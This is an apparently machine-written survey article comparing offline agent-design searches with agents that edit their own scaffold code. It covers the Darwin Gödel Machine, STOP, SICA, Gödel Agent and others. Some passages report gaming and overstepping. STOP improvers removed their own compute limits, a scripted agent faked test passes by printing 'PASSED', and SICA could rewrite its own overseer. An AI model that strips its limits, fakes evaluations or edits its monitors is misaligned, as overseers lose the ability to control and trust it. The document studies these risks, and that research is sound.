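# Searching for agent designs in advance versus agents that modify their own running code

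## Agents, scaffolds and the programs that edit them

An AI agent is a large language model together with ordinary software that lets it act. The software sends text to the model, carries out the commands in the model's reply, and sends back the results. People have mostly written this software by hand, but in the past few years programs built on language models have begun to write and revise it too. Researchers have set this up in two ways. In one, a separate program tries out many agent designs, and its operators freeze the best one and release it. In the other, the agent edits its own code, either to produce its next version or in the middle of a job. Both approaches change only the software around the model and leave the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, as they were.

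Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call a model an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. The software around the model is its scaffold. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and note that many recent papers call it a "harness". Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, also include the sandbox in which commands run, the checks on results and the limits on what the agent may do. They also point out that the model is stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between calls. Anything an agent "remembers" is text that the scaffold stored and sent again.

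### One coding agent, part by part

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which coding agents write their own successors. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started it from a single simple agent. The agent's prompt gave the location of a code repository, a problem to solve there, and how the repository runs its tests. The agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing, creating or overwriting files. Its model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024.

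On each turn the model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply, which may contain a request such as "run this command". The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model makes all the decisions about what to look at and what code to write, but it only produces text, so the scaffold has to make every change to a file.

This makes small details of the scaffold matter. The first version of the file-editing tool could only replace a whole file, so to change one line of a long file, the model had to reproduce all the other lines correctly or work around the tool through the shell. Without any improvement in the model writing the patches, later versions of the agent could view a range of lines and swap one piece of text for another. They also gained a retry loop, in which the model attempts the task several times, seeing its earlier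 attempts, and another model picks the best result.

The remaining part is memory. In its simplest form, this is the full transcript, which grows until it fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold that keeps the whole transcript on file but gives the model a trimmed copy. The four newest tool results stay complete, but as the window fills, fixed rules cut older ones down to their beginning and end. Other rules detect signs of a stuck run, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way. In one run, on a bug in the web framework Django, the model repeated an earlier tool call without having edited any source code, and the scaffold inserted a message telling it to stop repeating itself and try another approach. Later in that run, the scaffold cut a tool result from 26,684 characters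 to 512 in the model's copy.

### How much the scaffold matters

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic way of grading them. Three come up constantly in work on self-improving agents:

- **SWE-bench Verified** gives an agent a real Python repository and a real issue from GitHub, and grades its patch with the tests from the original human fix.
- **Polyglot** asks an agent to write code in several languages, such as C++, Rust and Python, mostly from scratch and in a single file.
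- **Terminal-Bench** sets jobs on the command line, such as compiling software, setting up an environment or debugging step by step.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified is saturated and can no longer measure frontier capability. Its scores are still useful for comparing two scaffolds around the same weaker model.

Some of those comparisons show large differences. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple starting scaffold and in the best scaffold the system found. The model solved 19.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the best one. Lewis ran an open Qwen model on 169 tasks from the same benchmark, with a context window of only 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model solved 43 tasks with the plain transcript and 72 with the trimmed view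 and the stall rules.

Both results started from a poor baseline, though. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a deliberately bare agent, and Lewis's control runs kept running out of context. When Lewis widened the context window to 262,144 tokens, the gap nearly closed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains were also uneven. On Polyglot, the scaffold it had evolved on that benchmark raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

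Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three scaffolds that people use in practice: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also reran the same agent with nothing changed, a control that most such comparisons lack. No scaffold led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did a rerun. The scaffold did matter in some cases, but in opposite directions. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.

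In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that scores differed by 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds on a set of Terminal-Bench-style tasks, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

The age of the model probably explains part of the disagreement. In the scores that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects from other publications, the older GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference may come from the models rather than the scaffolds. So a program that improves scaffolds has a lot to improve when it starts from a crude scaffold or a model with little room to work in. When it starts from a mature product and a strong model, it may make runs cheaper more easily than it raises scores, and its changes for one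 model may not help another.

### Task agents, improvers and the tasks that judge them

The task agent does the work on which the system is scored, such as fixing a bug. The improver proposes and writes changes to a scaffold. Many papers, including *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), call it the meta agent. The improver is usually a language model with its own scaffold. The one in *Hyperagents* starts with only the location of the agent's code, the results of earlier evaluations, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

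In a typical round, the improver reads the code and the records of past failures and writes a change. The changed agent then attempts some benchmark tasks, and the system uses a rule to decide whether to keep it. Many systems store earlier versions in an archive alongside the current best, so the search can branch from them again. This is useful because an edit that lowers the score at first can still contain a tool that becomes useful after two or three more edits. The archive also lets the search recover from a bad edit, which it couldn't do if it kept only the latest version.

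The choice of tasks matters as much as the rule. Researchers divide them into three groups, as in other machine learning:

| Tasks | Use |
|---|---|
| Training tasks | The search runs candidate agents on them, and the improver learns from the results |
| Validation tasks | The search uses their scores to choose between versions |
| Held-out test tasks | Researchers use them only at the end, to measure the version that won |

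The division guards against inflated scores. If a search tries eighty versions on the same fifty tasks and keeps the best, the winner's score partly reflects skill at those particular tasks and partly luck. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent had scored about 14% on both, so those 50 tasks were not simply easier.

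Held-out tasks can also differ in kind from the training tasks. In one *Hyperagents* experiment, agents write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. The training task is to make the robot walk forward, and the held-out task is to get its torso as high as possible. The held-out task requires jumping, which a reward for walking does not produce. Zhang and colleagues used no validation set for coding tasks, so the training scores also guided the choice of which versions to build on.

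### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the world, and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites and, for each, tries to prove a statement of this form:

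*utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the present one*

When the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, so the improver is part of the agent and can rewrite itself. The right-hand side of the inequality covers continuing with the present program, which includes continuing to search, so the proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. The left-hand side includes everything the new program will go on to do, including further rewrites. A single proof therefore covers all the later self-changes that depend on this one, and if the axioms are right, nobody needs to check again.

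Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to pass over some good rewrites, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. It also has to pass over rewrites whose proofs would take too long. Some proofs would be easy, such as one showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile. But nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will respond to a new tool, so nobody can prove that a typical edit to a modern agent is worth making. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test-running tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another.

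*The Self-Improvement Problem* describes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", which accepts a change only if it comes with a proof. Later systems use test results instead. Earlier programs had also judged changes by their results. In the 1980s, a program named EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, though Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to prune the bad ones. Schmidhuber's learning programs of the 1990s changed themselves, measured whether reward then came in faster, and undid the changes that had not helped. Part of the appeal of proof was that it would replace slow tests. If a machine can judge a behaviour only by watching it for a lifetime, it can test only one. Benchmarks avoid this by using short tasks, but one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench still took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

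Most of the differences between the two kinds of system follow from dropping the proof. Without one, somebody or something has to do the testing. Chen and colleagues stress that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, whether a test suite, another model or a person. An evaluator is worth little if the agent can tamper with it. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, graded each agent in the same sandbox where it had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could leave the bug unfixed, replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", and receive full marks. They now grade every patch in a fresh copy.

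A test also covers only the tasks in it, and chance affects the result. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A search that judges dozens of edits on 50 or 60 tasks will sometimes keep an edit that did nothing. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes confirming each change with separate tests and spreading a fixed allowance for error over the whole series of changes. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement stays below a level the user picks. The method requires more testing and misses some good changes, and its guarantee holds only for the objective that the tests measure.

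The timing of edits also matters, because a test result applies only to the version tested, whereas a Gödel machine's proof extends to later rewrites. If all the editing happens before release, the last test describes the agent that people use. If the agent continues to edit itself, each edit creates an untested version, and an edit made in the middle of a task can take effect before anyone can test it. Existing systems differ on whether the program that improves an agent should be outside it or part of it. Meta Agent Search uses a fixed designer outside the agents it produces, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has each agent write the next.

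## What separates an outside designer from an agent that edits itself

The formal difference is whether the improver stays the same from round to round. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, express it with two update rules. The first describes an agent that a fixed procedure improves from outside:

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

The letter π stands for the agent's policy, the whole procedure it follows on a task. For a language-model agent, that means the task agent's prompts and code. The subscript t counts rounds, so πₜ is the current version and πₜ₊₁ is the next. I is the improver, which takes the current version and some feedback and returns a new version. The feedback rₜ is a score:

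rₜ = U(ℰ, πₜ)

Here ℰ is the environment, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. U is a utility function that takes an environment and a policy and returns a number.

The second rule describes an agent that edits itself:

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

The new symbol g is a general goal, such as solving the given problem with the highest accuracy. More importantly, the improver now has a subscript. It is an input because it can read its own code, and an output because each round can produce a new improver along with a new policy. In the first rule, I has no subscript because every round uses the same improver.

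Suppose round 1 produces a better file-editing tool, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Under the first rule, the new version solves its tasks with the new tool, but the improver keeps editing with the old one. Under the second rule, the improver can use the new tool too, which makes the edits of round 2 easier. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) give this as a reason for building such a system. They say gains in coding ability may help with later improvements, and they hope the gains will compound. But a bad edit to the improver can also damage whatever it writes next.

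Both rules simplify by describing a chain in which each version comes from the one before, whereas a search with an archive can branch. Real improvers also receive more than one score. In Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, the improver in Meta Agent Search reads an archive of earlier designs and their results. This improver is still fixed, because nothing it reads changes its own code.

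### The same difference in one line of code

The appendix of *Hyperagents* contains two algorithms that differ on a single line. Zhang and colleagues use one for their main system, DGM-Hyperagents, which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the other for a baseline. Both search from an archive in the same way, choosing parents and writing a child from each. In the main algorithm, this line writes the child:

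`a' = a.Modify(a, A)`

In the baseline, the line is:

`a' = a0.Modify(a, A)`

The parent is `a`, the child is `a'`, the archive is `A`, and `a0` is the initial agent. The program before the dot edits the first program in the brackets. In the main algorithm each parent edits its own code, while in the baseline `a0` edits every parent's code. The baseline's children may contain altered improver code, but the search never runs it.

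This lets researchers test whether an evolving improver helps while holding everything else constant. *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses a similar baseline, as does *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), in which an agent revises itself using records of its earlier revisions.

The pseudocode also shows that "itself" refers to the agent's code, not necessarily the model it uses. In one SelfSearch configuration, the same scaffold used GPT-5.6 Sol to edit code and GPT-5.6 Luna to do benchmark tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot experiments, the improver and the task agent also shared their code, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the editing and OpenAI's o3-mini did the tasks.

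The original Darwin Gödel Machine falls between the two approaches because a fixed step chooses each edit and the evolving agent makes it. Before a parent edits anything, the system runs this step, `InstrGen(a)`, which gives a model a handwritten prompt with the agent's code, the log of one attempted task and the test results. The model proposes one general improvement, written like a GitHub issue, and the parent then implements it.

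The earlier paper, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes this step as the parent analysing its own logs, and says the design removes the need for a fixed, handcrafted meta agent. *Hyperagents*, which shares two authors with it, calls the same step a handcrafted mechanism and a bottleneck. Both descriptions are defensible, because a model writes a new plan each time but works from a prompt that the system cannot change.

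### Four questions inside one contrast

People often present the choice as one between designing an agent from outside and letting it modify itself. But the Darwin Gödel Machine ends up on different sides depending on who is sorting. Its developers contrast it with Meta Agent Search, because their improver changes during the search. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, whose agent writes its own tools in the middle of a task, class it among the offline methods, which learn on a benchmark and then deliver a static agent. They are answering different questions, and the popular contrast contains four of them:

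- Who makes the edit, a fixed improver or an evolving one?
- When does the edit take effect: in the running process, in the next version, or after release?
- How long does it last, for one task or permanently?
- What lies outside the editable boundary, where the system cannot change anything?

The two update rules specify only who makes the edit. The second rule would describe both an evolving improver that rewrites a program already running and one that writes a new program for somebody to start later.

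Edits to an agent differ in when they take effect. A successor edit changes a copy of the agent and takes effect when that copy runs, while a live edit takes effect in the agent that is already running. SelfSearch uses successor edits. The agent edits a copy of its own repository, and the code it is running on stays unchanged until it has finished, so the original is still intact if the agent breaks the copy.

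Robeyns and colleagues had to enforce this separation in their Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA. While SICA works, a second model, the overseer, reads its activity at intervals and can send it messages or stop it. The overseer has instructions to step in at once if SICA, while improving its own code, tries out a new tool directly in its running process. It should then tell SICA to start the new agent as a separate program or write a test script. The running process still contains the old code, so trying the tool there would not test the edit.

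Whether an agent edits its running code is separate from whether it keeps changing after release. An agent could make live edits throughout development and then be frozen before anyone uses it. A deployed agent could also write a successor every night and restart from it every morning, without ever editing running code. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes archiving a candidate from adopting it. Archiving only preserves the candidate for further search, while adoption requires a person or rule to promote it into the software that later tasks will use. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent can serve as an improver without ever being released as a product.

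A system can keep some products of an edit and discard others, so parts of an edit can last for different lengths of time. Xia and colleagues discard their evolved agent after each task, and suggest saving its useful tools in future work. Yang and colleagues begin SelfSearch by having the initial agent revise itself twice, with a different instruction each time. They discard both revised programs but keep the records of how the agent made them, and the next round of agents reads those records.

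An agent's memory changes constantly, and it would be odd to call every new line in a log a self-modification. Wei and colleagues exclude adding to a log and shortening the context under fixed rules. They count learning a reusable procedure or changing the policy for managing memory as a revision, provided the change carries over to later runs.

What an agent can edit varies more than phrases like "the entire codebase" suggest. DGM-Hyperagents can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow. In the main experiments, it cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. SelfSearch also describes the agent's whole repository as editable, but the basic loop that calls the model and runs its tools was moved out of the repository into a fixed runtime. The runtime also sets the model, its reasoning effort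 and the spending limits.

Robeyns and colleagues made SICA's oversight mechanisms editable along with its tools. This matters for safety because an agent could rewrite the overseer that would monitor its successor.

A boundary in the wrong place can change what an experiment measures. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) first put the limits on running time and model calls in the improver's own prompt. The improver could edit that prompt, and later versions of the improver removed the limits, so the researchers moved them into the description of the scoring function. Yin and colleagues tested Gödel Agent on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. It scored 64.2% when restricted to GPT-3.5 and 90.6% without that restriction. They attribute the difference mainly to the agent calling stronger models such as GPT-4o, so although the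 system did perform better, the gain shows little about the quality of the scaffold.

### The questions applied to eight systems

Meta Agent Search clearly uses an outside designer. An improver running on GPT-4 writes each agent as a single Python function, `forward`, which takes in a task and returns an answer. In most experiments, these agents run on GPT-3.5. The improver never edits itself, and the search finishes before the final tests.

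STOP is harder to place, because it has no separate task agent. The program that it improves is the improver:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

L is the language model. The function û, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility, measures how good an improver is. It runs the improver on a set of tasks, each with a starting solution and a way to score solutions, and averages the final scores. In each round, the improver from the previous round receives its own source code to improve and û as the measure of success.

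So STOP fully meets the second rule for rewriting itself, but it never edits a program while that program is running. The old improver returns the text of a new program, which runs in the next round. Zelikman and colleagues describe the process as an expensive "pre-optimization" step, done once so that the resulting improver can help with many later tasks. They decline to call it full recursive self-improvement because the language model stays the same. That would also apply to every system in the table below.

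Gödel Agent edits its own code while it runs. It uses monkey patching to replace functions in the memory of the running Python program, and the new code takes effect the next time its main function calls itself. But Yin and colleagues tested it only after it had finished editing itself. For each benchmark, they ran six optimization cycles of up to 30 rounds, using validation tasks for feedback, and then ran the optimized agent on the test tasks.

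Gödel Agent's methods section describes the updates as happening at training time, but its discussion describes the agent as modifying its code "during test time". The experiments match the methods section. The benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence about an agent that changes in use than the mechanism would suggest, and are closer to the evidence from an ordinary offline search.

Live-SWE-agent is nearly the reverse. It changes its policy while it works on the test problems, by writing and revising tools, so its scores include the effects of its edits. In one case it wrote a script to print library catalogue records in readable form, which helped with a bug in software that handles them. However, most of the improver is fixed. The main loop and the prompts to consider making tools stay the same, and a new tool can help it make another only until the task ends.

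Whether this counts as self-modification is debatable. Any coding agent with a shell can write a helper script, and Xia and colleagues describe the underlying scaffold as unchanged. The case for including it is that tools are part of a scaffold, and by the end of a task the agent can do with one command what took several at the start. The table lists it as a live edit and shows its narrow scope in the last column.

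| System | Who makes the edit | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | What lies outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Fixed improver | In the next candidate, during offline search | Permanently, in the archive | The improver, the framework around `forward`, the scoring |
| STOP | Evolving improver, rewriting itself | In the next version, during offline search | Permanently | The model, the scoring function, the number of rounds |
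| SICA | Evolving improver: the best version so far | In the next version, during offline search | Permanently, in the archive | The models' weights and the outer loop that picks the best version |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Evolving improver, following a fixed instruction step | In the next version, during offline search | Permanently, in the archive | The instruction step, the model, archive upkeep, parent selection |
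| DGM-Hyperagents | Evolving improver | In the next version, during offline search | Permanently, in the archive | The evaluator, task data, model, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, parent selection |
| SelfSearch | Evolving improver: the latest version in each line | In the next version, during offline search | Permanently, in the archive | The model and tool loop, model settings, spending limits |
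| Gödel Agent | Evolving improver | In the running process, during optimization | Permanently, unless a later edit replaces it | The goal and scoring function; the choice of model in the restricted version |
| Live-SWE-agent | The working agent, with a mostly fixed improver | In the running process, during a task | One task | The model, the agent loop, the standing prompts |

Seven of the eight systems come from papers that present them as self-improving or self-evolving. Five of those seven (STOP, SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine, DGM-Hyperagents and SelfSearch) edit a copy in an offline search. They differ from Meta Agent Search in who writes the next version, but as with Meta Agent Search, the researchers can stop the search, choose a version and test it before anyone relies on it.

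Only Gödel Agent and Live-SWE-agent make live edits, and only Live-SWE-agent was still editing itself during the main measurements. No system in the table has an evolving improver that makes permanent live edits to an agent already in service, which is probably what many people imagine when they hear "self-modifying AI". The results from these eight systems therefore provide little direct evidence about such an agent.

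### Where other researchers draw the line

Robeyns and colleagues call a system self-improving only if the agent that does the task also improves itself. They say Meta Agent Search does not qualify because one agent does the task and another improves it. In SICA, the same agent does both.

This test works for the two systems being compared, but it combines two properties that don't always occur together: the improver also does the tasks, and the improver can change. DGM-Hyperagents has a separate task agent and improver in one editable program, and the improver can rewrite itself. Read strictly, the test would not count it as an agent that edits itself, although its improver is more open to revision than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. If self-editing matters because improvements might help produce further improvements, the test should be whether the improver evolves, and it matters little whether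 the improver also does the benchmark tasks.

Robeyns and colleagues also dispute how far Gödel Agent modifies itself. They write that it has special tools for changing small parts of itself as it runs, and that it is not a general-purpose coding agent. Yin and colleagues say it can read and write all of its own code. Both groups accept that the edits happen in a running process, but they disagree about how much of its code the agent can edit.

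Wei and colleagues draw the line at what happens in continued use. Their definition of self-evolution has two requirements:

- The system must use feedback from its own runs to revise its scaffold, and must keep the mechanism for doing so again.
- Later runs must load the revisions it has accepted.

A program exported from a search meets this definition only if its deployment still includes an update mechanism. The frozen winner of a Darwin Gödel Machine run would therefore not meet it, even though many self-edits produced that program. Live-SWE-agent would not meet it either, because it discards its tools. A commercial agent would meet it if a fixed outside optimizer kept revising the agent from its logs, even if a person had to approve each revision. Wei and colleagues treat changes to the update mechanism as a further level of recursion, which their basic definition does not require. For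 someone responsible for a deployed agent, the basic definition may draw the more useful line, because it identifies software that will keep changing after it is tested.

Ren and colleagues define self-improvement more broadly, as any update to the model or the scaffold that the system itself brings about. They sort the field by what changes and by where the signal for the change comes from. Some other surveys sort it by what evolves, when and how. These schemes help readers find similar methods, but Ren and colleagues' main categories do not distinguish edits to running code from edits to a copy.

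### Whether self-reference removes the limits of human design

Yin and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed improver can miss better designs, because an improver designed by humans may not be able to reach them. Under the second update rule, the agent can also rewrite the improver, which they say lets it search the full space of possible agents. They go as far as to claim that their agent can improve itself "without any limitation".

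*Hyperagents* contains a related argument about infinite regress. If a fixed improver limits the agents it produces, a second improver can be added to work on the first. But then the second improver is fixed and sets the limits, and adding a third leads to the same problem. Making the improver part of the program it edits ends the regress without another layer.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a fixed improver cannot reach some designs. Hu and colleagues, whose own improver is fixed, point out that a search over Python code can in theory find any agent design, because Python can express any computable procedure. A fixed improver does limit the order in which the search tries designs and how likely it is to try them. This matters a great deal in practice, when a search may have perhaps eighty attempts. An evolving improver can change those odds, though it can also get stuck.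 Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's early feature ideas strongly influenced its later ones, and that a poor start often led to a series of poor variations.

Gödel Agent also depends on human choices. Yin and colleagues wrote its goal, starting policy and first tools. Its score on MGSM fell from 64.2% to 49.4% when they removed its built-in error handling, and to 50.8% when they removed the tool that let it reason before acting. The agent could write replacements, but it did not make up the loss during these runs.

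Zhang and colleagues, who developed DGM-Hyperagents, make a more modest claim about what self-reference achieves. They write that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as the hardware, the execution environment or the objective. In their view, making the improver editable moves that boundary a long way outward, and later work could move it further. They deliberately kept the evaluator outside the boundary to prevent tampering with the scores and to keep runs comparable.

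In a supplementary experiment, the system could also edit the rule for selecting parents, which was otherwise handwritten. It started with random selection, and the most recent agent could rewrite the rule. In every run, the system soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard formula that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to agents with few children. The handwritten rule still had the highest median score, although the differences were not statistically significant.

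## Changes made before release: fixed designers and agents that build their successors

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers ran offline searches with editors ranging from a fixed designer to an agent that the same search had produced a few rounds earlier. They used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the frontier. The scores are useful for comparing versions within one experiment, but they don't show how well agents perform today.

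### Meta Agent Search, a fixed designer

In Meta Agent Search, the designer writes only the `forward` function. Hu and colleagues supplied the rest, a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python for calling a model and formatting prompts. The `forward` function can call the model several times, give each call a different role, and combine the answers with ordinary code.

The archive usually starts with some agents that people designed. One asks the model to reason step by step, another has it criticise and revise its own answer, and a third stages a debate between several copies. Each round then has five steps:

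1. The designer receives a prompt with the framework, examples of common coding mistakes, and the archive of earlier agents with their code and scores. The prompt asks for an "interestingly new" agent that will score well.
2. The designer explains its idea, names the agent and writes the code.
3. It reviews the draft twice, first for novelty and bugs, and then against the list of common mistakes.
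4. The system runs the agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, the designer reads the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
5. The system stores the agent and its score in the archive, even if the score is poor.

The score measures only how well the new agent does its tasks, and nothing measures the designer. The designer receives only each agent's overall result, not the logs of failed tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest giving it those logs as a future improvement.

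Hu and colleagues ran the search for 30 rounds on each of four benchmarks, with GPT-4 designing agents that ran on GPT-3.5. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, the best agent scored 79.4 out of 100 on held-out questions, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On MGSM, which tests school mathematics, the scores were 53.4% and 39.0%. The gains were only 3 to 4 points on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so these two gains could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of these questions, and no scaffold could supply it.

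A run cost about $300, most of it spent on testing the candidates.

They also ran the search for 25 rounds on small puzzles from ARC, where the solver has to infer from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The best agent it found has the model write five candidate programs, collects comments on them from a simulated human reviewer and three simulated experts, revises the programs three times and combines the best ones. With GPT-3.5, this agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, while the best hand-designed agent solved 8.0%.

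To remove repetition from the comments, this agent's published code splits them into single words, discards the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model that revises the programs receives a jumble of words instead of the comments. The search scores only whole agents, so it can keep a broken part if the other parts work well enough.

### Whether the designer learns from its archive

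Hu and colleagues describe the archive as a set of stepping stones. In the ARC run, collecting varied feedback appeared in round 5, expert reviewers in round 11 and human-like feedback in round 12, and the best agent combined all three. The designer may have learned from its earlier work, but it might also have reached similar designs without doing so, since GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of text about prompting before the search began.

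El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by varying what they showed the designer. In one version it got the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search. In another it got only the hand-designed starting agents, so each round was a fresh attempt, and in a third only the highest-scoring agents so far. The table shows how each version's best agent did on held-out questions, averaged over three runs.

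| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Designer sees whole archive | Designer sees starting agents only | Designer sees top scorers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The designer did worse with the whole archive than when it ignored its earlier work, mostly because of a gap of more than 10 points on MGSM. Showing it only the top scorers fixed this, and El and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen selection of earlier designs helps. The selection clearly helped compared with showing everything, but the evidence that it helped compared with showing nothing from earlier rounds is weak. Its average on held-out questions was slightly lower, and three runs are too few to separate results this close.

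One of Hu and colleagues' own experiments gives some support to this. When they started the MGSM search with an empty archive, the best agent scored 67.5%, compared with 53.4% when they started with the hand-designed examples. They suggest that having no examples led the designer to explore more widely. On the other three benchmarks, though, starting with an empty archive gave slightly or clearly lower scores.

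Much of Meta Agent Search's success may come from writing many agents and keeping the best, with little learning between rounds. If so, the method would still be useful, but the archive would matter less than its role in the algorithm suggests.

El and colleagues also asked whether the discarded agents were worth keeping. If different agents solved different questions, an operator could send each question to the agent most likely to answer it. But the agents tended to succeed on the same questions, especially when the designer was shown only the top-scoring agents. The designer that did not use its earlier designs produced the pool of agents that together answered the most questions.

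The cost of the search was also hard to recover. The designed agents cost more per question than the starting agents, so their extra accuracy had to make up for both that and the cost of designing them. On DROP and MMLU, their cost per correct answer, including the search, fell below that of the starting agents only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two benchmarks it never did. This calculation depends on 2025 prices. It also treats a correct answer as worth only what it costs to produce, which would understate the value of accuracy in fields such as medicine.

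### STOP, an improver applied to itself

In Meta Agent Search, nothing the designer discovers can change the designer. Zelikman and colleagues had already built a system without that limit in 2023. The improver in STOP is a short program that takes another program and tries to return a better one:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Here s is the text of the starting program, u is a function that scores programs, L is the language model, and s′ is the result. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first improver by hand. It prompts the model for several improved versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best.

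The meta-utility scores the improver itself:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over every task (u, s) in D

D is the set of tasks, and |D| is the number of tasks in it.

Because û takes the text of a program and returns a number, the improver can use û in place of u when it works on its own source code. The improver tries several new versions of itself and returns the best, which runs the next round. The search takes a lot of computation because scoring each candidate requires running it, with all its model calls, on every task.

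The main task was "learning parity with noise". Each example is a string of ten bits, with a label for whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong. A program's score is its accuracy in predicting the correct labels of new strings. While the improver is improving itself, its prompts contain only a template with gaps where a task would go, so the model cannot simply write parity tricks into the improver.

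Average accuracy on new instances of the task rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had started ahead, at 65% against 61%. GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs at first, and more of them ran out of time. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. Accuracy also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly, because many of its edits were harmless changes to documentation or wording.

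Applying an improver to its own code can make a weak idea worse. GPT-3.5, for example, proposed an improver that replaced strings at random in a program's lines, with a low probability for each line. This often left short task programs undamaged, but the improver's own code was longer and more likely to break. In other runs, GPT-3.5 produced an improver that returned whatever it received, which ended further progress.

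GPT-4's better improvers used standard search methods. Several kept a list of the best programs so far and worked on those. Others used genetic algorithms or simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program early on to avoid getting stuck. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the more successful improvers, unchanged, on five new tasks, and it beat the handwritten improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem. The researchers did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than scaffolds that experts wrote by hand.

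The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves small algorithms. Zelikman and colleagues expected improvers that do this well to also be good at improving improvers, but they acknowledge that this doesn't have to be true. STOP also keeps a single improver with no archive, so if a round makes it worse, the next round starts from the worse version.

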